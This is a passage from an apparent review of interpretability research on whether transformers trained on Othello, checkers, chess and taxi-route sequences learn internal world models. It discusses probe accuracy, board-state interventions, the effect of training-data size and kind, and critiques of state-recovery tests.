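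They then switched off the neurons linked to one such pattern. Outside the 16 central squares, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the rule they appear to represent, although the model can usually predict the move in other ways.

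Cao and colleagues studied how the random-game model's activations differ between legal and illegal moves. They divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that enclose no enemy disc, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish these types. The researchers also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one ply to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

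Chawla and colleagues extended the mine-or-theirs result to Othello variants with different rules, again using only generated games. In models trained on two variants at once, they could change the encoded board for one variant almost as well using probe directions from the other variant as using probe directions from the same variant.

Vafa and colleagues tested both of Li and colleagues' models on different move orders that lead to the same board, but studies of individual neurons and circuits have concentrated on models trained on random games. It is therefore unclear whether training on human games produces a less complete version of the same mechanisms or different mechanisms. Sorting the championship model's illegal choices into Cao and colleagues' three types would be a simple first step. Many choices of occupied squares would suggest a failure to remember earlier moves, while many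 choices that enclose no opposing discs would suggest trouble with flips or with the rule itself.

### Separating the kind of game from the number of games

The championship model's weaker results could come from having less data. Its roughly 112,000 training games contain about 6.7 million moves, while the 20 million random games contain about 1.2 billion. The network has about 25 million adjustable parameters. With so few moves per parameter, the championship model could fit details of its training games that do not carry over to new ones.

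Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, provide a comparison with equal numbers of games. They trained seven language-model architectures on championship and random games, using sets of different sizes. The results for a GPT-2 network with no previous training on text show how much the number of games matters:

| Illegal top predictions | Championship games | Random legal games |
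|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Søgaard, 20,000 games of each kind | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Yuan and Søgaard, all games | about 5.6% | under 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, all training games | 5.17% | 0.01% |

When both models are trained on 20,000 games, the one trained on championship games chooses fewer illegal moves. The model trained on random games does better only when it has far more games than the other. Li and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that a model learns more from a random game than from a championship game.

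A rough calculation suggests that the number of games, rather than the kind, could explain most of the original gap between 5% error and nearly zero. The full championship collection is about six times as large as the 20,000-game set, and the error on it is about a third as high. If the error kept falling at this rate, 20 million championship games would bring it down to about 0.2% or 0.3%. Two measurements are too few to establish such a trend, and nobody has 20 million championship games to test it with.

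**Each model is tested on its own kind of game**, so the 17.7% and 26.8% come from tests of different difficulty, and the reversal at 20,000 games does not show that championship games teach the rules better, either. Strong players often repeat openings and agree on good moves, so a model can do well on new championship games by choosing a move that is popular in similar positions, even if it has learned little about the other legal moves. Random games rarely repeat each other beyond the first few moves, so a model tested on them has to find a legal move on an unfamiliar board.

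A fair comparison would train both models on the same number of games and test each on both kinds. If the championship model did well on championship games but badly on random ones, it would have learned legal moves mainly in familiar positions. If the random-game model did well on both, it would have learned the rules more generally. The probes should be compared in the same way, because boards from expert games may be easier or harder to decode than boards from random games. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity later compared human, engine and random games in sets of equal size.

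Yuan and Søgaard also had their models predict two moves instead of one. This is a harder test of the world model because the second move must be legal on the board left by the first move and its flips. If the second move were no harder than the first and the errors were independent, a model that gets 5.6% of single moves wrong would make at least one error in about 11% of pairs. A higher rate would suggest that the model has particular trouble updating the board after its own move.

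### A similar comparison in checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) made a similar comparison in checkers, with an even larger difference in the number of games. They used 22,607 human games from an online collection and 16 million random legal games, about 700 times as many. They kept the random games between 100 and 400 characters long so that they would be about as long as the human games.

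Checkers pieces move diagonally on the 32 dark squares and capture by jumping over enemy pieces. A game record gives the squares where a move starts and ends, such as 15x22 for a capture, but not the captured piece's square, so a model has to work out part of the change to the board, as it does with flips in Othello. Joshi and colleagues trained transformers with one to eight layers to predict these records one character at a time, using a vocabulary of 17 characters.

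To test whether each model had learned the rules, they had it generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first error. They also trained linear probes to classify the 32 playable squares as mine, theirs or empty.

| Eight-layer models | Human games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in 100 generated games | 4,808 | about 100 |
| Best probe accuracy | 86.6% (layer 7) | 87.2% (layer 6) |

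The results for legal moves are the opposite of Li and colleagues'. All 100 games generated by the eight-layer model trained on human games were legal throughout. A four-layer model did equally well, and a two-layer model produced 93 fully legal games. The model trained on random games made only about one legal move per game, if the counts in the table are comparable. Yet the board was about as easy to read from its activations as from those of the model trained on human games. Probes on an untrained network reached at most 75.7%.

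The test somewhat favours models trained on human games. Joshi and colleagues sampled moves from each model's probabilities and stopped at the first illegal one. A model trained on human games can keep to common moves, while one trained on random games should choose rare and common moves equally often. Gaps in the second model's knowledge of the rules therefore show up sooner.

This is unlikely to explain a result as low as one legal move per game. Checkers has only seven possible first moves, and a model trained on millions of games should easily learn them and many of the replies. Together with the good probe results, this suggests a problem with training or text generation, such as move-formatting errors. Joshi and colleagues report that training on random games was less stable and list the failure to generate valid games as a limitation.

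The perfect score for human games should also be read with caution. Training ran for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences per step. If each sequence was one game, the model saw each human game about 2,700 times, but each random game about four times. After so many repetitions, a model with 25 million parameters could reproduce long stretches of its training games, and the test counts a copied game as valid. A test like Li and colleagues', which withheld an opening from training, would help distinguish copying from knowledge of the rules.

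The probe results are easier to compare, but they also do not separate the effect of the kind of game from the effect of the number of games. Training on 22,607 human games, repeated many times, made the board about as readable as training on 16 million random games did. The probes also do not distinguish ordinary pieces from kings, which are pieces that have reached the far side and can move backwards, so a model could score well without tracking everything it needs to choose a legal move. Joshi and colleagues did not intervene on either model's encoded board to test whether the model uses it.

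## Testing whether different move orders lead to the same state

Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two Othello models using only their predictions, without probing their activations. The test relies on different move orders leading to the same board. In Li and colleagues' layout, for example, Black can open at C5, White can reply at C6 and Black can continue at D6. Black can also swap its two moves, with the same reply in between. Either way, the disc on D5 changes colour three times and ends up black, and White then has two legal moves, C4 and E6. A model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both orders.

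By this standard, the random-game model is almost perfect and the championship model fails completely. But part of the gap comes from how the test treats legal moves that experts avoid.

### The game as a finite automaton

Vafa and colleagues describe a game as a deterministic finite automaton. This is a finite set of states with a rule δ(q, a) that gives the next state when a player makes move a in state q. In Othello, a state is the board plus the player to move. Illegal moves lead to a "reject" state with no way out. Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q, of any length, and let Lₘ(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after the move sequence s. The model has recovered the game if

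Lₘ(s) = L(q)

for every state q and every sequence s that leads to it.

They prove that this holds exactly when the model accepts all the legal next moves, and no others, after every legal sequence. Perfect prediction of single next moves is therefore enough, but a model can predict them almost perfectly without tracking the state at all. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that a full column takes no more discs. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the state of the board. Yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, no column is full in about 99.3% of possible states, and in those states all the model's predictions are legal.

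Longer continuations can reveal differences between states that a single move does not. Suppose column 3 has room for one more disc in state A and for three in state B. Playing column 3 once is legal in both states, but playing it twice in a row is legal only in B. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, for any two states in an automaton without redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of these continuations, each cut off at the first move that is legal from only one state. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, no continuation shorter than four moves reveals the difference.

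### Compression and distinction

A trained transformer gives every move some probability, so the researchers need a rule for which moves count as accepted. In the main tests, a continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its moves a probability above 0.01.

The compression test uses two move orders that lead to the same board. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that appeared in at least two of the games. They had the model generate 30 complete continuations after the first move order, using only moves above the cutoff. They then checked whether every move in those continuations also passed the cutoff after the second move order. If any move failed, the pair scored 0. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass.

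The distinction test uses two move sequences of equal length that lead to different boards. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of continuations in the model's own boundary that are actually legal from the first board and illegal from the second. Complete boundaries are too large to list, so the researchers estimate the true one from 30 random legal continuations and the model's from 30 continuations that it generates.

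| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The untrained network's recall of 0.14 probably results from the cutoff. The network spreads its probability over about 60 tokens, or roughly 0.017 each, so small random differences determine which moves pass the cutoff.

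Vafa and colleagues conclude that the random-game model, unlike the championship model, recovers the true game. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa suggests that random play helps because it includes "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". The random-game model may also do better because it was trained on far more games.

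### How a perfect model of experts would score

The cutoff suits random games, but as the earlier example with 30 legal moves showed, it penalises models that imitate people accurately. A model whose probabilities exactly match how often experts play each move appears to reject many legal moves.

This directly lowers distinction recall, because the test draws its true boundary from random continuations. In that example, the human players choose only five of the 30 legal moves often enough to pass, so a random legal move has a 1 in 6 chance of passing and a continuation of two such moves has a 1 in 36 chance. A perfect model of these players would have a recall of at most 17% if every distinguishing continuation were one move long, and at most 3% if every one were two moves long. The limit should be higher in Othello, where positions usually offer fewer moves, but nobody appears to have calculated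 it. Without that limit, the championship model's recall of 0.27 is weak evidence of how well it knows the rules.

Distinction precision has a similar problem. If experts often play a move on one board but avoid it on another where it is also legal, a calibrated model accepts it only on the first. The test counts this as a false distinction.

The cutoff alone cannot explain the championship model's compression score of 0.00. If the model's predictions depended only on the board, every move would have the same probability after both move orders, and the pair would pass at any cutoff. The score therefore shows that the predictions depend on move order. This could mean that the model fails to track the board, but move order can also carry information about the players.

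Suppose cautious players choose a certain legal move 3% of the time and aggressive players choose it 0.5% of the time. If 60% of the players who reach a board by one move order are cautious, the correct prediction is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2%. If only 10% of those who reach it by another order are cautious, the correct prediction is 0.75%. A perfect model accepts the move after the first order and rejects it after the second, so it fails the test.

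Chess research supports the idea that human moves depend on more than the position. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) added the last 20 moves to the input of a position-only model, which raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5.24 percentage points. *Chessformer* also gives its human-prediction models earlier positions, on the grounds that players form plans and reveal weaknesses. Both papers used online games between players of widely varying skill. Othello champions probably differ less from one another, so move order may reveal less about them.

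Even a small effect could matter, though, because a pair of games passes the compression test only if every check passes. Two random games rarely reach the same board after the first ten moves or so, which leaves about 50 moves in each continuation and about 1,500 checks per pair. If one check in 500 failed independently, only 5% of pairs would pass. Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. In similar tests on taxi routes, raising the number of continuations from 10 to 30 lowered one model's score only from 0.14 to 0.10, so its failures were concentrated in certain pairs. Still, a score of 0.00 does not measure how strongly the championship model's predictions depend on move order.

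The openings also put the championship model at a disadvantage. Because they come from random games, many would never occur between champions, and the model's training data do not determine what a calibrated model should predict after those openings.

No published reply appears to address the calibration objection directly, but later work has proposed alternatives to the cutoff. *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, by Laufer and Kleinberg (an author of the original tests), compares probabilities instead. A model matches an automaton if its predictions differ by at most ε after sequences that lead to the same state, and by at least δ on continuations that separate different states. Under this definition, a small change in probability no longer turns acceptance into rejection. But a correct model of human players could still make different predictions after two move orders that lead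 to the same state, and rare legal moves would still contribute little to the difference between states.

Balogh and Jelasity call the cutoff "ad hoc" and test chess models with attacks that do not use one. They also argue that soundness, which means never choosing an illegal move, is the most one can hope for. They cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no method can learn exactly, from examples, every language that a finite automaton can describe. Othello has finitely many games, so enough random games would include all of them, but no real collection comes close. Distinction recall measures whether a model accepts every legal move, which training on expert games does little to encourage.

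### Replacing moves during a game

A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues tests only whether a model's moves are legal. The model plays out a game, but the researchers replace each of its moves, with a set probability, by another legal move. The replacement is either random or the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of games completed without an illegal move.

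| Chance of replacing each move | Championship model, random replacements | Random-game model, random replacements | Championship model, least likely replacements | Random-game model, least likely replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% | 70% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 97% |

The calibration objection does not apply here, because the model passes as long as the move it chooses is legal, even if it gives most other legal moves almost no probability. Information about the players should not make it choose an illegal move, because the players make only legal moves.

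The championship model scores 100% without replacements, which seems inconsistent with its 5.17% error rate on real championship games. The difference is probably because the model's own games follow very familiar lines. In the taxi version of this test, the model always makes its most probable choice. If the Othello version does the same from the opening position, all the games one model plays without replacements are identical, and the 100% comes from a single legal game.

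At a 1% replacement rate, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement. If the championship model completed all of those games legally, it completed only about a quarter of the rest legally, given its total of 66%.

At a 10% replacement rate, the championship model chooses about 54 moves per game. If each move had an independent 5.17% chance of being illegal, which is the error rate on real games, about 6% of games would finish legally, close to the 5% observed. At a 50% replacement rate, the model chooses only about 30 moves, so the same error rate would let 20% of games finish legally. Only 1% did, which implies an error rate of about 14% per move. These estimates are rough, since the reported standard errors suggest about 100 games per condition, but they indicate that the championship model makes more errors as play moves further from championship games, while the random-game model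 remains reliable.

This is the best evidence from these tests that the championship model has learned the rules less generally. It does not show whether the cause is the kind of game or the number of games. The random-game model also has an advantage, because random replacements produce positions like those in its training data.

### The same contrast in taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the Manhattan models, which learned taxi routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A state is the current intersection and the destination, so two routes lead to the same state if they reach the same intersection with the same destination.

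Nearly all the top predictions of every trained model were legal turns, but the model trained on shortest paths scored only 0.10 on compression precision and 0.20 on distinction recall. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 and 1.00. When 75% of turns were replaced at random, the random-walk model still completed 74% of its routes validly, while the shortest-path model completed none.

The calibration objection is stronger for shortest paths than for expert games. There is usually only one shortest path between two places, so a perfect model of the data gives almost all its probability to one turn, and lowering the cutoff cannot raise its recall. In a smaller run of the test, Vafa and colleagues lowered the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the shortest-path model's recall rose only from 0.18 to 0.29. Either faithful imitation of the data or a poor map could explain this small rise.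 They did not report the same comparison for Othello, where it could be more useful because experts vary their moves. If the championship model gives unpopular legal moves clearly more probability than illegal ones, a lower cutoff should raise its recall.

The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 raises a different problem, because this model should give legal turns enough probability to pass. Vafa and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence of an incoherent map. The street map they reconstructed from the model's routes also contained impossible streets and flyovers.

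In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the same model's activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. They also changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

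The model's activations encoded the correct shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs checked from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed it. In another experiment, the routes stayed fixed and only the destination changed. Compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the model still encoded the shared intersection correctly in 99.8% of cases.

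Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the long continuations that follow. The signal for a taxi's position weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in the training data. The model then confuses intersections and sometimes chooses an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success in the test with replaced turns from 63% to 72%. Vafa and colleagues' results fit this account, since the random-walk model scored 1.00 on compression when they checked only single turns.

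A model can therefore get a low compression score even when it recognises that two routes lead to the same place. The equivalent check for the championship Othello model would compare the boards that a probe reads after two move orders, but no one has run it. The model's probes get about six squares wrong on average, so it would be useful to test whether they make the same mistakes after both orders.

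If a model fails when moves are replaced, it can't use a map or board reliably in unfamiliar situations, though it may still have one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* makes a related point about reliability.

This 2025 paper compares four training methods on the same random walks. All four models produced legal turns 100% of the time on ordinary routes, but they differed in compression and in how well they handled replaced turns.

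Beckmann and colleagues also found a difference between the data sources when they looked inside the models. By the same standard that gave 99.6% for random walks, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model. They could identify 17.1% in a model trained on slightly varied shortest paths, which has the same architecture as the random-walk model but saw a third as many routes. The shortest-path models' weaker results therefore do not come only from the cutoff.

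### Boards that share the same legal moves

The random-game Othello model's near-perfect scores also have limits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a test with no acceptance cutoff to examine how Othello models apply what they have learned to new tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labelled games, and checked the labels it gave to other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board.

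A transformer first trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network without that training scored 0.71, so learning to predict moves did not make it more consistent. The trained models also tended to treat different boards alike when the boards had the same legal next moves.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations. Individual intersections are still distinguishable, so a model can group intersections by legal moves and still have an accurate map. The grouping also makes some errors harmless, because if the model mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other. In Othello, grouping by legal moves may help explain how a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly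 without relying on the full board when it learns something new.

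## Board state in chess models trained on Lichess and Stockfish games

Researchers can't easily test in Othello whether the championship model did worse because people played its training games or because it had too few of them, since nobody has millions of championship games. Billions of human chess games, however, are available online. Karvonen conjectured that the shortage of games was the cause and trained chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as the Othello championship collection contains.

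An earlier blog post by Karvonen, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, explains why it matters outside board games whether world models emerge only from random data. If they did, the Othello results might not apply to models trained on what people write. Random legal games are easy to generate, but nobody can produce useful code by sampling evenly from all possible programs.

The Lichess games contain 6.5 billion characters. At about 5.6 characters per ply, that is roughly 1.2 billion moves, about as many as in the 20 million random Othello games. Karvonen trained two models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million, each for about nine passes through the collection.

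The smaller model chose a legal move 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%, compared with about 95% for the championship Othello model. Copying whole games cannot explain these rates, because Karvonen checked 100 games that the model played and found that all of them differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

These results show that a model trained on human games can learn to choose legal moves reliably, but they do not establish why the championship Othello model did worse. The chess and Othello models differ in both the game and the amount of training data, and Othello's board may be harder to track because the move records leave out which discs flip. A direct test of the effect of data size would train the same chess network on about 130,000 Lichess games. The closest existing evidence comes from Toshniwal and colleagues, whose chess model chose legal moves far more often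 when trained on 200,000 games than on 15,000.

### Reading the pieces from activations

Karvonen's models process games one character at a time, so many of their activations fall in the middle of a move, when the board has no clear state. Karvonen therefore applied a linear probe for each square at the full stop after each move number, when White is about to move, and trained a second set of probes for Black's turns. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others, none of them from the models' training data.

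The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer model and 99.1% in the 8-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. As in Othello, the models encode each piece as belonging to either the player about to move or the opponent, so a single linear probe for white and black pieces, used at every turn, reached only 86%.

Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one. The larger model's peak was only slightly higher, so six layers are nearly enough to compute the board. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how such a model works out the position.

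Easy squares could inflate these figures. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a probe can guess much of the board from how much text has gone by. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, checked this on the 8-layer model by ignoring empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. The F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the pieces and reports few that aren't there, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the probes also work for pieces that have moved.

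The chess work still lacks a stricter baseline like Garg's for Othello. A chess version could place each piece on the square where it last landed. This rule would get many squares right without using information about how pieces move. It would fail mainly where the notation leaves something out, such as which of two knights has moved. Without this baseline, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 75% and 99.6% requires knowledge of the rules.

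### Deleting a piece from the encoded board

To test whether the models use the encoded board, Karvonen deleted one piece from it in each of 5,000 positions. The program first found the model's most likely move, for example a pawn move from c2 to c3. It then removed that pawn from a copy of the real board and subtracted the pawn's probe direction from the model's activations. It sampled five moves from the model's probabilities and checked whether they were legal on the altered board.

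Deleting the piece that the model was about to move makes the test harder to pass. If the program deleted a random piece, most of the model's usual moves would still be legal, so the edit would appear to work even if it did nothing.

| Model | Moves legal on the original board | Moves legal with the piece deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
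| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, only about 41% of moves are legal on the altered board. The illegal moves are typically attempts to move the deleted piece. The edit raises the legal rate to 92% in the larger model.

The edited 16-layer model's moves are legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the original one, so at least 6.6% of its moves are legal only because the piece is gone. An example is a queen moving to the square that the deleted pawn occupied. The unedited model almost never makes such moves. This is further evidence that the edit does more than make the model avoid the deleted piece. A model that only did that could still pass much of the test, but nearly all its moves would also be legal on the original board.

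The remaining 8% of moves are illegal even on the altered board. Ordinary mistakes account for little of this, since the unedited model makes illegal moves only 0.1% of the time in the same positions. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, the post that introduced the experiment, Karvonen leaves open whether the edit is too crude or the model represents the board poorly.

The main experiment used one fixed edit strength for all positions. When Karvonen later tried a range of strengths for each move and looked for one that produced legal moves, the legal move rate reached about 98%. This is an upper bound, because the search used the answer it was supposed to predict, and repeated attempts can succeed by luck. It still suggests that most of the failures come from the edit rather than from missing information about the board.

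Finding the right strength in advance is harder. Karvonen tried setting it with the formula

s = (A·P − t) / (V·P),

where A is the activation vector, P the probe's direction for the piece, V the vector to subtract and t the score that the probe should give afterwards. With t = −10, the probe reads the piece as equally absent in every position. Yet this did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a single fixed strength. Making the probe's reading uniform evidently does not make the effect on the rest of the model uniform.

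In Karvonen's example, the edit removed the pawn on c2 from the probe's map of White's pawns, but it also made the remaining pawns less distinct. This can happen because subtracting αv from the activations changes the score for another direction w by −α(w·v), which is zero only if w and v are perpendicular. There are 736 combinations of piece and square, excluding pawns on the first and last ranks, but a 512-dimensional vector has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. If every combination has its own direction, some pairs cannot be perpendicular.

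The blur therefore shows that deleting one piece can disturb the model's information about others, but it doesn't prove that the model was unsure where the other pawns stood before the edit. This disturbance may cause some of the 8% of moves that were illegal. Some deletions may also expose the king to check, which leaves very few legal replies. Karvonen does not sort the illegal moves by cause, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

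### From correct squares to correct boards

An accuracy of 99.6% per square sounds nearly perfect, but a board has 64 squares. If errors were independent, the share of boards without any error would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77,

so about one board in four would contain a mistake.

At 99.6% per-square accuracy, the average board has 64 × 0.004 = 0.26 wrong squares. Every flawed board has at least one wrong square, so at most 26% of boards can be flawed, whether or not the errors are independent. If all the errors fell on completely wrong boards, 99.6% of boards would be perfect.

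| Square accuracy | Wrong squares per board | Fully correct boards, minimum | Fully correct boards, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.26 | 74% | 77% |
| 99.2% | 0.51 | 49% | 60% |
| 98.6% | 0.90 | 10% | 41% |
| 95.0% | 3.20 | 0% | 4% |

Karvonen's first post reported 99.2% per-square accuracy. A commenter on the forum version noted that this was consistent with only 50% of positions being entirely right, and asked whether Karvonen had checked. As the table shows, 50% is close to the worst case. Neither the posts nor the later paper gives a figure for whole boards.

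In another online discussion of the same result, one participant argued that how much of the board the model needs matters more than how easily a probe can extract it. A model can predict moves well even if it represents some squares imprecisely. Another participant replied that training for prediction does not reward a model for keeping details that do not improve its predictions.

The legal-move rate supports this argument. If about 23% of the 16-layer model's boards contain an error but only 0.2% of its chosen moves are illegal, fewer than one flawed board in 100 leads to an illegal move. A misplaced rook in one corner doesn't affect whether most pawn moves are legal. Some of the errors may also come from the probe rather than the model.

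The share of boards a system gets entirely right depends on both its per-square accuracy and how its errors are spread across boards. Researchers have rarely measured accuracy for both squares and whole boards, but they have for systems that read positions from pictures of chessboards. *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) describes one that got 99.57% of squares and 76.61% of whole boards right, very close to the 76% expected if errors were independent. An older system, Chesscog, got 99.77% of squares right and 93.86% of boards, compared with the 86% expected from independent errors. Its mistakes were concentrated on fewer boards, which had more than two wrong squares each on average.

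Mistakes in following a list of moves probably also cluster. If a knight moves to d2 and the model picks the wrong knight, it gets d2 right but is wrong about the two squares where the knights stood before the move. If every mistake affected two squares, 99.6% square accuracy would mean that about 87% of boards were correct.

The average also combines easy and hard positions. If half of all positions contained no errors, per-square accuracy in the other half would be 99.2%, and if errors were independent, only 60% of those boards would be fully correct. Whole-board accuracy at each stage of the game would be more informative than a single average. The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* tests exact state tracking, but its models receive the board as a training target, so its scores don't show how accurately models trained only to predict moves track the whole board.

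### Models trained on games by Stockfish

Before turning to Lichess, Karvonen hoped that games by a superhuman chess engine would provide better data than human games. For this dataset, Stockfish played 5 million games against itself. White always played at an Elo rating (an estimate of playing strength based on results) of about 3,200, above any human player, while Black's rating varied from 1,300 to 3,200. Karvonen also added a small share of games between Stockfish and a program that moved at random, hoping to make the model more robust.

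The appendix to Karvonen's first post compares models trained on the two sources. Each model processed 60 billion characters in total.

| Model | Legal-move rate | Square accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 16 layers, Lichess games | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 8 layers, Lichess games | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 0% | 70.6% |

Probes read the board slightly more accurately from the Stockfish model than from the Lichess model, and the two models made legal moves about equally often. The difference of 0.6 percentage points in square accuracy is too small to attribute to the engine games. When Karvonen repeated the experiments for the paper, the 16-layer Lichess model's score rose from 98.6% to 99.6%, a larger change than that difference. The paper gives no new probe score for the Stockfish model. The post also does not specify whether its probes were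 tested on Stockfish games or human ones, which may differ in difficulty.

In the discussion under the post, Karvonen estimated that the Stockfish model played 100 to 200 Elo points better than the others, but cautioned that the test opponent was also Stockfish. The model's training games included many of the replies this opponent tends to make. Matches against human players or a different engine would show how much of the advantage carries over.

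Because Stockfish at full strength always played White, the dataset also confounds strength with colour. It contains almost no games in which White blundered and a strong Black player took advantage. Weak moves came mostly from Black, so the model had fewer chances to learn which unpopular moves are legal for White. Scores averaged over both colours could hide this difference. Swapping the colours in half of the games would remove the confound.

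Karvonen's results show that a model can learn to track the board about as well from engine games as from human games. Karvonen also trained models on mixed datasets, including one split equally between Stockfish games and games by Lichess players rated above 1,800. The post's table doesn't give these models' legal-move rates or probe scores, so it doesn't show whether combining the two kinds of games helps. Balogh and Jelasity later compared chess datasets more systematically.

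### Activations after different move orders

If a chess model tracks the board, its activations should be similar after different move orders that reach the same position, such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) tests this by comparing activations. Vafa and colleagues ran a related test in Othello, using the model's predictions instead.

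A 12-layer model trained on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. Most of its errors came immediately after a pawn promotion. This fits the expectation that models learn slowly from rare moves, since promotion tokens make up about one in 1,000 tokens. Most of the players in the training games were presumably human, but the collection includes games by bots.

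Davis and colleagues searched 200,000 move sequences for boards that at least ten different sequences reached. They measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the last layer, the similarity was on average 0.70 higher for sequences that reached the same board than for randomly paired sequences. This difference was 0.04 before the first layer, grew almost steadily with depth, and was statistically significant in every layer.

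Davis and colleagues show that activations for the same board resemble each other more than activations for unrelated boards do. This is weaker than their conclusion that the activations do not depend on the path by which a game reaches a position. Two sequences that reach the same board usually contain nearly the same moves, so even a model that only represented which moves were played, without working out the board, would pass the test to some extent. A stricter control would compare such sequences with others of the same length that share most of their moves but end on slightly different boards.

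A chess model's activations should depend partly on the earlier moves, because the arrangement of the pieces does not fully determine which moves are legal. If White's king moves to e2 and back to e1, the pieces may stand exactly as before, but White can no longer castle. In human games, the earlier moves also carry information about the players' skill, which Karvonen found that the Lichess models encode. The activations after two move orders could be very similar and still differ in how they represent castling rights and skill.

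The same study repeated the piece-deletion experiment on a larger scale, with nearly 500,000 edits. It added up the probability that the model assigned to legal tokens instead of sampling moves. The total was 41.0% when the piece was deleted from the board but not from the activations, and 88.8% after the activations were edited to match. These numbers are close to Karvonen's, although the model, notation and measure differ.

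As a control, Davis and colleagues replaced the probe's direction with a random vector of the same length. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vector, but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's direction. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

Probes for the board state were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, but edits to it worked best between layers 3 and 7. Similarly, in Karvonen's 8-layer model, editing a single layer worked best at layer 5, one layer before the probes were most accurate. The model may already have used the board state by the layers where it is easiest to read, so editing it there would be too late.

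This model was trained on almost six times as many games as Karvonen's models, but its square accuracy was only about 95%. The lower accuracy may reflect differences in probing rather than worse board tracking. Davis and colleagues took activations from the last five tokens of each game, so they tested mostly late positions and sometimes probed in the middle of a move, whereas Karvonen probed at White's turns throughout the game. Differences of this size between studies are therefore weak evidence about which training games work better.

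### Sparse autoencoders in chess and Othello

Probes can find only what researchers tell them to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for patterns in activations without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a large set of feature vectors dᵢ, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b.

Each fᵢ(x) is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. If a model represents the board in separate parts, some features might correspond to single facts, such as a knight on f3.

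Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on the 8-layer Lichess chess model and a similar number on Li and colleagues' random-game Othello model, which has the same architecture. They used the activations after layer 6 in both models. To measure coverage, they found the feature that best detects each possible fact about a square and averaged the F1 scores. To measure reconstruction, they rebuilt the whole board from features that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a particular piece on a particular square.

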